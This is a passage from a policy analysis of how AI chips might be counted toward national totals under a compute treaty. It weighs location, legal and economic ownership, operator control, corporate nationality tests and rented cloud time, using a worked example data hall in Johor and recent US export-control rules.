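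The Convention can let states' duties overlap this much because its limit is zero, so nobody needs to work out whose total a shell counts towards. A cap on chips would require dividing them between countries, so this wording suits a duty to declare data centres better than it suits a cap. The rule on abandoned weapons also suits chips poorly, because it assumes the host wants to be rid of what was left behind, as it would with old poison gas. If the American company abandoned the example hall, Malaysia would probably want to keep the chips.

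### No rule for tenants

The example hall would be treated very differently under these treaties, if chips were weapons and all the countries involved were parties.

| Rule | Who answers for the 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | The United States, if the parent and its subsidiary count as one fleet |
| CFE Treaty, 1990 | The United States and its alliance, if Johor is inside the zone |
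| CFE adaptation, 1999 | The United States under its national ceiling and Malaysia under its territorial ceiling |
| New START | Nobody, because the hall would be illegal |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Malaysia, Singapore and probably the United States |

*Arms control rules applied to the example hall.*

China does not appear in the table, although a Chinese lab uses 60% of the hall. The negotiators had no reason to count weapons by user, because armies operate their own weapons. The closest cases to shared use were West Germany's missiles and Britain's Tridents, and each involved two close allies with agreements that lasted for decades. A cloud customer, by contrast, can rent 6,000 chips today and give them up next month without any chips crossing a border. The 1999 ceilings come closest to covering everyone involved, but even under them the lab could raise its share of the hall from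 60% to 100% without changing any country's total.

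## Should a chip count for the country of its owner or operator?

If chips counted for their owner's country, American companies could not escape a US cap by building in Abu Dhabi or Johor. Ownership also looks easy to track, because every chip has an invoice and companies that spend billions on chips report the spending to investors. CoreWeave told US regulators that it had 250,000 AI chips running at the end of 2024. Epoch AI could use that figure and later disclosures to estimate the company's holdings a year later to within about 5%.

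But "owner" has two meanings. The legal owner holds title to the chips and is usually the buyer named in the contract of sale. The economic owner bears the risks and takes the benefits, losing money if the chips sit idle and keeping any profit they earn. A company that buys chips with its own cash is both, but when the financing comes from outside, the legal and economic owners are often different.

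### Who owns SpaceX's leased chips?

The AI company xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, leases some of its chips from a fund run by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a summary for investors from the firm that led the lending, describes a deal from the same month. A new special-purpose company raised $3.5 billion of debt and $1.9 billion from Valor's investors. It bought $5.4 billion of AI chips directly from the manufacturer and leased them to SpaceX for five years. Under this "triple net" lease, SpaceX pays tax, insurance and maintenance as well as rent.

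In January, Apollo (2026) had announced a deal of the same size that included Nvidia GB200s. Epoch AI puts the cost of complete servers at just under $50,000 per GB200. At that price, $5.4 billion would buy roughly 110,000 chips, or about 270,000 H100e, which is 27 times the size of the example hall.

The special-purpose company has legal title to the chips, but SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock-market listing, calls what appears to be the same deal a "failed sale-leaseback". In a sale-leaseback, a company sells something and immediately rents it back. Accountants treat this as a sale only if the buyer gains control. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion*, explains that xAI's subsidiary kept effective control of the chips, which made Valor more like a lender. SpaceX therefore recorded a debt of $5.4 billion. An earlier Valor lease failed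 the same test, and SpaceX kept those chips in its accounts as its own property.

Economic ownership is split too. SpaceX can use the chips and owes the rent even if they sit idle. Its lease payments total $6.6 billion, about $1.3 billion more than the chips cost. Interest on the debt, at 7.375%, would take between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion of that difference, depending on how quickly the special-purpose company repays the debt. The rent alone would therefore leave Valor's investors with little or no profit, so most of their gain depends on what the chips are worth when the lease ends in 2031.

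| Definition | Owner of the leased chips |
|---|---|
| Legal title | The special-purpose company |
| Company accounts | SpaceX |
| Risks and benefits until 2031 | Mostly SpaceX |
| Value left in 2031 | Investors in Valor's fund, including Nvidia |
| First claim if the payments stop | Lenders led by Apollo |

*Five ways to identify the owner in the February 2026 deal.*

None of this affects a national account yet, because SpaceX and the special-purpose company are both American and nearly all of SpaceX's long-lived assets are in the United States. It would matter if the special-purpose company were foreign, and such financing is spreading. The trade publication Capacity describes a $35 billion financing vehicle for Anthropic's chips in which the chipmaker Broadcom covers any shortfall owed to the senior lenders, so Broadcom bears part of the risk without being the tenant. According to Paul,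 Weiss' *Apollo Partners with NVIDIA to Establish AI Compute Infrastructure Financing Platform*, Nvidia and six financial institutions hope to raise over $500 billion of outside money for AI infrastructure. Half of that, spent on chips at GB200 prices, would buy about 12.5 million H100e, more than half of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

### Moving chips off an account

Suppose that a treaty counts chips by legal title, looking through subsidiaries to the parent, and that the United States has reached its cap. The US cloud company in the example hall could still expand:

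1. Investors in Abu Dhabi set up a company in the UAE.
2. The cloud company sells it the hall's 10,000 H100e.
3. The Emirati company leases them back the same day for five years.
4. The cloud company spends the proceeds on another 10,000 H100e.

The American account is back at its cap, but the cloud company now runs 20,000 H100e instead of 10,000. The first 10,000 count for the UAE, although they are still in Johor with the same staff and customers.

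Counting by economic ownership would probably stop this version, because a five-year lease covers most of a chip's useful life, so the deal wouldn't qualify as a sale, just as SpaceX's didn't. Lawyers could respond by shortening the lease to two years with no promise to renew, and the deal might then qualify. Accounting standards also differ between countries, so the buyer and the seller might both list the chips as their own, or neither might. A treaty would need its own test and inspectors with the right to read the contracts. Even the contracts might be unreliable if the two sides are close, as with Valor, whose founder is on SpaceX's board.

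A strict test of economic ownership would also count some ordinary cloud customers as owners. Anthropic is paying SpaceX $15 billion a year for computing until May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. If Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity, it bears much the same risk as a company that leases chips. The main remaining difference is that SpaceX operates the machines. Treaty drafters who wanted to distinguish owners from customers would therefore need a test of control, based on who operates the chips.

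### The parts of control

"Control" covers at least five powers, and different parties may hold them.

- Physical access is the ability to enter the hall and unplug, remove or destroy the machines. It requires people on the spot.
- Administrator credentials are the passwords and keys that let someone start jobs, install software and create accounts. They work from any country.
- The power to refuse service includes closing a customer's account and cutting off the hall's electricity or network connection.
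- Suppliers of firmware and parts can withhold updates and repairs. This takes effect slowly.
- A home government can order a company to use any of the powers above that the company has.

Only administrator credentials let their holder run something on the chips immediately. The other powers mostly let someone stop the chips, or take them over after a delay. A data hall may have five parties that can stop its chips but only one or two that can train a model on them. The credentials matter most for a cap on what each country can train, but the power to refuse service may be enough for a rule that makes some government responsible for shutting down a forbidden training run.

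A cloud company and its customer can also each hold credentials for the same servers. A customer that rents whole servers usually gets full administrator rights on them, while the cloud company keeps lower-level access that lets it wipe the servers or switch them off. When a customer only sends requests to a model that the cloud company runs, the company keeps nearly all the rights.

### What a home government can order

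Under the US CLOUD Act, the government can order American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. The Act applies to data in a company's "possession, custody, or control", so moving the servers or their legal title to another country is not enough to escape it.

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Microsoft France's legal director, Anton Carniaux, under oath. The questions concerned data from the body that buys for French schools and town halls, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. The senators asked him to guarantee that this data would never go to foreign authorities without French agreement. Brussels Signal's *Digital vassals* (2025) quotes his answer as "No, I can't guarantee that". ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* reports another line from the hearing, "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

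Carniaux was describing a legal possibility, and the testimony isn't evidence that Microsoft had handed over any French data. But it does count against the view that local servers are enough. An American order could reach the data even though the customer and the Microsoft subsidiary were both French and, as PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* notes, the data was in the EU.

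The CLOUD Act is only limited evidence for counting a chip for the country of its owner or operator, because it does not let American authorities order Microsoft to start or stop a training run in France. Sanctions and export rules are more relevant to stopping a customer, because they can forbid American companies to serve it. Richardson and colleagues note that China, like the United States, has passed laws that make its companies comply with demands for data stored abroad.

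### What sovereign clouds change

The French Senate's inquiry concluded that the state had failed to protect public data from the technology giants, according to the Senate's *Commande publique Essentiel*. Cloud companies sell "sovereign clouds" to customers who worry about this, but the label covers several arrangements.

In the mildest arrangement, an American company keeps the data in Europe, has European staff run the service and lets customers hold their own encryption keys. This can make a legal order for data much less useful, since the company may have only encrypted files to hand over. But it does little to change who controls the chips, because the American parent still owns the business, writes the software updates and can switch off the servers even if it can't read the data on them.

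In another arrangement, a local company runs an American company's software under licence, as the French firms Orange and Capgemini do with Microsoft's through their joint venture Bleu. The local company has the administrator credentials and can decide whom to serve, but it depends on the United States for updates. If these stopped, it could probably keep running the old version for months, with a growing number of unpatched security flaws.

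The most complete change is to replace the American operator. France's Health Data Hub, a platform for medical research data that had used Microsoft's cloud, chose the French provider Scaleway in 2026, according to a speaker in the French National Assembly's *Compte rendu*. The speaker also said that the European Commission was using Scaleway and other European companies to move its agencies' systems. Counting by operator would assign any chips involved to France or another European country, even though the hardware may well still be American.

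### Why count by operator?

Export controls apply when a chip is shipped, and governments have few ways to change the terms afterwards. An operator manages the chip every day, so Richardson and colleagues argue that governments could use operators to regulate chips that are already abroad. Operators could keep records of who uses the chips, check what AI companies claim about their computing, and cut off customers who break the rules. In the example hall, Washington could have the operator cut off the Chinese lab without moving the chips.

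This supports counting the hall's chips for the United States. A state that is accountable for a count should be able to change it, and the United States can change what happens in this hall more easily than it could in one with a Malaysian operator. It would also need to deal with only a few companies. American firms operate about half of the non-US capacity in the study, measured by value. They account for all the investment with an identified operator in 26 countries, while Chinese firms do so in 8.

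The main objection is that control is shared and comes in degrees, so the choice of country can be arbitrary. A cloud company that rents out whole servers has less control over them than one that runs the customer's models itself. Assigning each chip to one country would treat both companies as having full control. Dividing each chip between countries by percentage would require a formula that nobody has proposed.

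Control is also hard to verify. An inspector can count servers but not copies of a password, and a company can't prove that nobody else has its password. Public sources don't identify the operator for a quarter of the AI investment in Richardson and colleagues' dataset, though a treaty could require states to disclose the operator.

A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems by counting each chip for the home country of the company with the highest administrator rights over it. Inspectors could pick a rack at random and ask the company to pause it from headquarters. A successful pause would show that the company can control the rack, but it wouldn't rule out that others can too.

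Even a good test would not stop customers from changing operators. The more often Washington gave orders through American cloud companies, the more reason foreign customers would have to follow the Health Data Hub in leaving them. Fewer chips would then count for the United States, and the count would be accurate because American influence would have shrunk too.

### Ownership and control in the example hall

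| Test | Who meets it | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Legal title | The Singapore subsidiary | Singapore, or the US if the parent's nationality decides |
| Economic ownership | The US cloud company | US |
| Physical access | The subsidiary's staff, the building's owner and the Malaysian authorities | Malaysia |
| Administrator credentials | The US cloud company; also the Chinese lab, if it rents whole servers | US; also China for 6,000 H100e |
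| Power to refuse service | The US cloud company for tenants; Malaysian authorities for the whole hall | US and Malaysia |
| Firmware and parts | Nvidia, if the chips are Nvidia's, and other suppliers | Mainly the US |
| Home government's orders | Washington through the parent, Singapore through the subsidiary, Beijing through the lab | US, Singapore and China |

*Title, economic ownership and the parts of control in the example hall.*

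The United States appears in most rows, but the rows aren't equally important. In a dispute between the United States and Malaysia, physical access could matter more than all the other rows, because Malaysia might seize the hall.

The five-year leaseback to Abu Dhabi would move legal title to the UAE and leave the other rows almost unchanged. If the US cloud company instead kept the chips but hired a Malaysian firm to run the hall, and gave it the only administrator credentials, title and profits would stay where they are. Under a count by operator, however, the 10,000 H100e would move from the US total to Malaysia's. The handover might take a few days if the same engineers changed employers.

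## How is the nationality of a cloud company or joint venture decided?

Counting by owner or operator assigns a chip to a company, so counting it for a country also requires deciding the company's nationality. Lawyers and officials use several tests, which can give different answers for the same firm. ByteDance, which created TikTok, is a Cayman Islands company with its headquarters in Beijing, and it has said that international investment firms own about 60% of it. Depending on the test, its chips could count for the Cayman Islands, China or the investors' home countries.

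### Five tests of nationality

International law traditionally gives a company the nationality of the country under whose law it is incorporated. The usual authority is the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited (Belgium v. Spain)* (1970). Barcelona Traction was a holding company incorporated in Toronto in 1911, with its head office there and subsidiaries that supplied electricity in Catalonia. Belgium accused Spain of unlawful measures against the company and brought a claim for its Belgian shareholders. The court rejected the claim by 15 votes to 1. It held that harm to the shareholders' interests, as distinct from the company's rights, did not entitle Belgium to sue. Canada was the state that could have protected the company.

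This judgment only weakly supports a rule on chips. It settled which government could bring a claim, not which government could use the power stations. The company was also incorporated and had its head office in Toronto, so the judges did not have to choose between place of incorporation and location of head office.

The headquarters test assigns a company to the country from which its managers run it. Courts in several continental European countries have long used a version of this test, called the "real seat", because a company may have little more than a mailing address where it is registered. A large company can have its chief executive in one country and its board meetings in another, so a treaty would have to specify which location counts.

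Officials can also follow the chain of ownership up to the ultimate parent and use the country where that company has its headquarters. Accountants already trace these chains when they prepare a group's accounts. If no shareholder controls a company, it is its own ultimate parent.

A fourth test is ownership above a threshold. The US Treasury has long treated a company as sanctioned if sanctioned people or companies own at least 50% of it. Other laws set lower thresholds, such as 20% in the 2024 US law that forced ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business.

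The last test is actual control. Britain's highest court used it in 1916, when the English sales company of the German tyre maker Continental sued over a debt. Germans owned nearly all of its shares and its directors lived in Germany, so the judges ruled that an English company could count as an enemy in wartime. Control can also come with very few shares. A Chinese state-backed investor owns 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary and has a seat on its board. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought all of U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government received a single "golden share" that lets it veto certain decisions, including moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh.

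### The American headquarters test for AI chips

Since 17 November 2023, US export rules have required a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a company anywhere outside the United States if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that Chinese companies could otherwise set up cloud servers in other countries and train AI models there. In some destinations, licence applications were likely to be approved for most buyers but refused for those with a Chinese headquarters or parent.

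A company can meet this test for two countries at once. A Shanghai-headquartered subsidiary of an American firm is Chinese by its own headquarters and American by its parent's. This overlap is acceptable in an export control because officials want to review the sale if either headquarters is in China. In a treaty, the same wording would count the subsidiary's chips toward both countries' totals unless the drafters gave the parent's headquarters priority.

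In 2025, exporters became unsure whether the requirement still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the part covering the most powerful chips into its own worldwide licence requirement, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that this announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until Congress had received it (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*).

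The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the licence requirement still applied because it predated the Diffusion Rule. The move had also made the requirement stricter. In 2023 exporters needed a licence only if they knew that the chips were going to such a company, but according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, they are now liable even if they did not know.

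"Bona fide" data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had, but Rosenbaum and Levitt note that the guidance does not define the term. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim criticised the administration for not updating the rules sooner. According to BTW Media's *Commerce closes AI chip overseas subsidiary loophole*, the uncertainty may have let Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips reach Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

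### The 50% affiliates rule

The United States also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence for some or all American goods. Before September 2025, a listing did not cover a subsidiary that was a separate legal company, so a listed company could avoid the restrictions by founding a new one. Kharon, which sells ownership data, identified two subsidiaries of the Chinese chip designer Biren that were not covered by its listing because they were formed afterwards.

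The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) extended the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company in which their combined stake is at least 50%. In one of the rule's examples, listed companies A and B own 35% and 15% of company C, so C comes under the restrictions. C owns 50% of company D, so D does too, although A and B together have a claim to only a quarter of D's profits. Significant minority stakes and shared board members do not trigger the restrictions, but exporters must treat them as warning signs.

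The rule was in force for only six weeks, from 29 September 2025 until 10 November, when a one-year US suspension began. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the suspension to the trade truce between the United States and China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China also extended its own suspension by two months.

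In December 2026, therefore, a listed company's separate subsidiary is again not covered by the listing unless officials name it. The headquarters test for AI chips is a different provision and still applies. The suspension is a reason to write the nationality test into a treaty's text, since one party could otherwise shift chips from one country's count to another's by changing its own regulations.

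### Control and economic share

Suppose company A owns 51% of company B, which owns 51% of company C, and C owns the example hall's 10,000 H100e. A can choose B's board and, through it, C's board, so A controls all the chips. But A has a claim to only about 26% of C's profits (51% of 51%).

| Shareholder | Economic share of C | H100e if split by economic share | H100e if the controller gets them all |
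|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26.01% | 2,601 | 10,000 |
| B's other shareholders | 24.99% | 2,499 | 0 |
| C's other shareholders | 49% | 4,900 | 0 |

*Two ways to divide 10,000 H100e among the owners in a chain of 51% stakes.*

With a third 51% link, A's economic share would fall to 13%, and it would still be in control.

The affiliates rule follows control in a chain like this. Cleary Gottlieb's *US Significantly Expands Export Control Restricted Party Lists to Reach Affiliates* infers that officials would use a "light switch" method, in which a company is either fully restricted or not restricted. Under that method, C would be restricted if A were listed, even though A gets only 26% of the profits.

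The method can also miss a company that A mostly owns. Suppose A holds 49% of C directly and 49% of a second firm, which holds the other 51% of C. A's economic share of C is 74% (49% plus 49% of 51%). But the second firm is not restricted, because A owns less than half of it. So only A's direct 49% of C counts, and C is not restricted either.

Splitting chips by economic share would avoid these jumps, and the countries' totals would still add up to 10,000. But it would count chips toward countries whose investors have no power to use them, and inspectors would have to trace every shareholder of companies whose stock trades all day. If a cap is meant to limit what each country can train, it makes more sense to count all the chips toward the controller's country and write rules against cases like the 74% one.

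### Four hard cases

ByteDance handed control of TikTok's American business to a new joint venture in January 2026. China Money Network's *TikTok Ban Lifted on US Government Devices Amid Ownership Shift* (2026) describes the new controllers as a group of American firms that includes Oracle and the investment company Silver Lake. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% threshold in the 2024 law. According to a memo that TikTok's chief executive sent to staff in December 2025, Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX would each hold 15%, affiliates of existing ByteDance investors would hold 30.1%, and other new investors would hold the last 5%.

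The venture is American by incorporation and headquarters, and most of its directors are American. But it would be Chinese under a rule based on the largest single shareholder, because ByteDance has the largest stake in that list. If officials counted ByteDance's investors instead of ByteDance itself, the Chinese share held through ByteDance would fall to at most 8% (40% of 19.9%).

American lawyers have already disagreed about this stake. An earlier law bans TikTok from government devices if it comes from ByteDance or "an entity owned by ByteDance". The Justice Department concluded in July 2026 that the ban no longer covered the app. PYMNTS's *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership* (2026) reports that the White House lifted the ban in August. Masnick, Bode and Gellis argue in *Bytedance stories* that on a plain reading the ban still applies, because ByteDance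 owns a significant part of the venture. A treaty that used the word "owned" without a percentage would invite the same argument over chips.

G42 has its headquarters in Abu Dhabi, and Sheikh Tahnoun controls it. In 2024 Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake of undisclosed size and received a board seat. Silver Lake, another American firm, also owns shares. G42 still counts as Emirati under every test. American influence over its chips comes mainly from the conditions on export approvals, which would be just as strong if Microsoft sold its shares.

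Suppose that an Emirati fund owns 51% of a joint venture, and an American cloud company owns 49% and runs the data centre under a ten-year contract. The venture would count as Emirati by incorporation, headquarters and majority ownership, but the American company's employees hold the administrator passwords. If large decisions also need 75% of the votes, either side can veto them.

An equal split is even harder to classify. In July 2025, the partners in Stargate Norway announced that Britain's Nscale and Norway's Aker would each own half of it. A threshold of "at least 50%" would make such a venture both British and Norwegian, while "more than 50%" would make it neither. A treaty needs a tiebreaker, such as the location of the venture's own headquarters.

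France combines several tests in SecNumCloud, its security label for cloud services. A provider must have its registered office and central administration in the European Union. No single company from outside the EU may hold more than 24% of the provider, such companies together may hold no more than 39%, and none may have a veto. These conditions are much harder to get around than a simple majority test, but a provider can meet them while running American software on American chips.

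The start-up Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. The US headquarters test treats such a company as Singaporean if its founders own the Singapore firm directly, with no Chinese parent company, even if the founders are Chinese citizens and many of the engineers are still in China. Soon after Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, China's commerce ministry announced that it would review the deal, despite the company's move. Megaspeed, a Singapore chip buyer that was once part of a Chinese gaming group, raises similar questions about nationality.

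| Company | Incorporation | Headquarters | Majority owner | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's US joint venture | US | US | None | Mostly US; ByteDance licenses the algorithm to it |
| G42 | UAE | UAE | Probably UAE | UAE, under American export conditions |
| Venture with 51% Emirati and 49% American ownership | UAE | UAE | UAE | US for daily operation; shared for large decisions |
| Chinese start-up after a move to Singapore | Singapore or the Cayman Islands | Singapore | Depends on the founders and investors | Singapore, China or both |

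*Nationality of four companies under different tests.*

### How companies can meet a test on paper

Changing the place of incorporation is the cheapest manoeuvre, because an agent can set up a company within days. Moving a headquarters means moving some executives and board meetings, but the engineers and chips can stay where they are. (Tax authorities have similar trouble with companies that choose where to be resident.)

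A Chinese parent could also get around the ultimate-parent test by transferring its foreign subsidiary to its founder personally, leaving the subsidiary with no parent company. The Bureau of Industry and Security partly anticipated this in its November 2026 rule, which requires chip exporters and data centres to check for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in China. But the licence requirement still depends on where companies are headquartered. The same rule makes Singapore less attractive as a place to relocate, since chips sent there now need a licence unless the recipient qualifies as American.

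An ownership threshold gives companies a reason to hold stakes just below it. If the United States had reached its cap, the cloud company in the example hall could sell 51% of its Singapore subsidiary to a Malaysian fund and keep 49%, along with a contract to run the hall. With a threshold of 50%, all 10,000 H100e would move from the American account to the Malaysian one. The company would give up 51% of the subsidiary's profits, but it could recover much of that by charging a high management fee.

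Actual control is the hardest test to meet through paperwork alone, because the company has to either give up real power or hide that it has kept it. Hiding it may require only a private agreement about how the new majority owner will vote, which an inspector who sees only the share register would miss.

### Remedies and what they cost honest firms

Beneficial ownership registers name the people who ultimately own or control a company. They help reveal who is behind shell companies, but the company usually supplies the information. Many countries set the threshold at around 25%, so five partners with 20% each might not appear. Disclosure rules have also loosened. The EU's highest court ended general public access to the registers in 2022 on privacy grounds, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting to its own register. A compute treaty could require only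 companies with more than, say, 1,000 H100e to report their owners, which would spare nearly all small businesses.

Look-through rules, such as the affiliates rule, disregard intermediate companies and follow the chain of ownership upwards. They handle newly founded subsidiaries well, but tracing ownership takes work. The Bureau of Industry and Security assigned that work to exporters, who are liable even for honest mistakes, and acknowledged that ownership information is scarce for private companies. It expected the main changes to add just over 200 licence applications a year. That figure understates the work involved because it excludes checks that find no need for a licence.

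In its note *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, one law firm hoped that a public internet search would be enough for small exporters. It also asked how officials would decide an application if they could not work out the ownership either. Firms that are unsure may refuse legal sales. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that small and medium-sized companies would "over-comply" with the 2022 chip rules for this reason. The bureau disagreed that only a few experts could understand those rules, but it simplified them.

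In a joint venture, an honest partner can come under restrictions because of who owns the other partner. The affiliates rule at first came with a temporary licence that, according to Cleary Gottlieb, covered certain ventures with partners from the United States or allied countries. The licence was due to expire after about two months, which is very little time to buy out a partner, but the United States suspended the whole rule before then.

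Presumptions save officials work by making the company prove its case. US rules already require chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres and need a licence. Morrison Foerster explains that since November 2026, some ways of overcoming the presumption depend on where the chip's designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. Honest designers with complicated ownership therefore have more to prove than their competitors.

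A treaty could use a presumption to ensure that every chip is counted for some country. It would be safer to keep counting a company's chips for the same country as before until the company shows that control has really passed to someone else. If chips counted for the host state by default, a company that wanted its chips taken off the American count could simply withhold its ownership papers. New companies have no previous count, so their chips would have to count for the host, which could demand the ownership papers before it connects the data center to the grid.

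## Should rented computing time count for the renter's country?

A lab that rents chips abroad keeps whatever model it trains on them. Counting chips by location or owner leaves out the lab's use of them, whereas counting by user assigns the Chinese lab's computing time in the example hall to China. No government is known to keep a count by user, but since November 2026 a data centre's access to additional American chips has depended partly on its customers' nationality.

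### How to calculate a user account

For one data centre, the calculation is its capacity multiplied by the share of its chip-hours that went to a country's customers. Adding up the results for all data centres gives the national account:

User account = sum over all data centres of (capacity in H100e × share of chip-hours sold to the country's customers)

The result is an average number of H100e over the period. Suppose the Chinese lab, besides its 60% of the example hall, rents a quarter of a 20,000-H100e data centre in Texas from January to June.

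| Data centre | Capacity (H100e) | Lab's share of the year's chip-hours | Added to China's account (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example hall, Johor | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| Texas | 20,000 | 12.5% (25% for half the year) | 2,500 |
| Total | | | 8,500 |

*One lab's contribution to China's user account.*

Until June the lab can use 11,000 H100e at once, so the annual average understates its peak.

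Chip-hours that nobody buys are not counted for any country unless the treaty assigns them to one. The operator's country is the natural choice, because the operator could use them itself. A company that trains models on its own chips, as Google does, has no invoice for that use, so it would have to declare itself as a customer.

### Why follow the customer?

The main argument for the user basis is that it credits chips to whoever gains the capability. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model whose benchmark results came close to those of the newest American models. The Next Web's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that a top White House official then accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. If the accusation is right, a location count would have credited Thailand with chips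 that helped build a leading Chinese model.

Counting chip-hours for the user's country also makes a cap hard to escape by building abroad. An American lab's chip-hours would count for the United States whether it rented in Texas, Abu Dhabi or Johor. Host countries wouldn't need large caps to make room for foreign tenants, and selling a data centre to a friendly holding company wouldn't change the count.

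A tenant has less control over chips than an owner. Chinese negotiators could reasonably object if 6,000 rented H100e that an American company can withdraw counted as much as 6,000 that an American lab owns in Texas. Counting chips by user measures what a country's labs can do while their contracts last, so it is more useful for limiting training than for estimating what each side would have after a break in relations.

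### When cloud access was no export

US export controls developed around goods that cross borders. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an advisory opinion that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS also took the view that a foreigner who used a program on an American server had not received an export, as long as they could not download it and got no code, licence key or controlled technology. A Chinese lab could therefore legally rent chips even if it was illegal to ship them to the lab.

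By August 2026 the bureau's enforcement staff were listing the countries where Chinese firms used Nvidia chips remotely, even though this was still legal. The new rule came out in November. BIS (2026) says in its press release that the rule aims to bring the controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipment. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text, which one policy expert quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen happen before.

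### How the November 2026 rule works

The rule controls the chips and does not regulate rental contracts directly. Suppliers need a licence to export advanced AI chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

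"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. At 15,800 TPP per chip, that is about 760 H100s, which would fill less than 8% of the example hall and draw under a megawatt. The Chinese lab's 6,000 H100e are nearly eight times the threshold. A customer just below the threshold, with 759 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, could still complete about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, more than nine times the level at which the MIRI draft treaty would ban a training run.

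An operator might try to split the lab across eight halls with 750 H100e in each, but the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sites run by eight separate companies with no shared network would presumably not be linked. That arrangement would be poor for a large training run, because the chips must constantly exchange data, but it would work well enough for inference, since each site can answer its own requests.

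A data centre's customers can also change after its chips arrive. If the example hall had opened with only Malaysian tenants and later rented 6,000 H100e to the Chinese lab, it would need a licence at that point. The licence requirement applies to whoever has the chips by then, even if they took no part in the original sale.

Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". The example hall would have to apply, cut the lab's computing to about 760 H100e, or risk losing future deliveries.

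The licence requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show people, because the bureau says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption makes some sense in a security rule, but a count by user would have to include the chips that run these systems, because the same hardware could often train a language model the following week. The exemption also makes the rule harder to check, since an inspector would need to know what the chips are running as well as who rents them.

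The rule follows the customer, but it would not produce the figures needed to count computing by user. TPP measures speed, so a company that rented 1,000 H100s for one week would apparently be over the threshold, while one that rented 700 all year would be under it despite using 36 times as many chip-hours. French or Malaysian customers don't count toward the threshold.

### What remains in dispute

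The largest legal question is whether the bureau has authority over existing data centres. Its powers concern the movement of goods, and The Next Web noted in August that it was unclear whether they covered cloud deals at all. Licensing a new shipment is a traditional use of those powers. It is harder to see what anyone exports or transfers when chips have been in Johor for two years and only the tenant changes. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". The 90-day provision partly avoids the problem because its stated penalty is the loss of future chips, which the bureau clearly can control.

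The threshold's effect also depends on how operators add up their customers' computing power. The rule's summary refers to data centres that supply "companies", while its background section refers to access for "an entity". If the threshold applied to each customer separately, 20 unrelated Chinese firms with 500 H100s each could fill the example hall without a licence. If it applied to all customers together, the second firm would put the hall over the threshold. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and how to add up computing power as key issues for companies to raise in public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027.

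US export rules often exempt a foreign-made product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. The November rule has no such exemption, so an American chip remains subject to the control after a Taiwanese firm builds it into a server.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle the question of authority by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend US export-control law to the use of controlled items over a network, including through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but the Senate has not. Nanos and colleagues still listed it among forthcoming legislation on 4 December.

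The bill would matter most for data centres inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may lawfully build one there and use it from abroad. The November rule applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it doesn't cover a chip that goes from a warehouse in California to a data centre in Texas. A law that covered remote access itself could apply to that data centre. Such a law would let the government require licences, but officials would still have to decide whom to restrict and above what amount.

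### Who counts as the customer?

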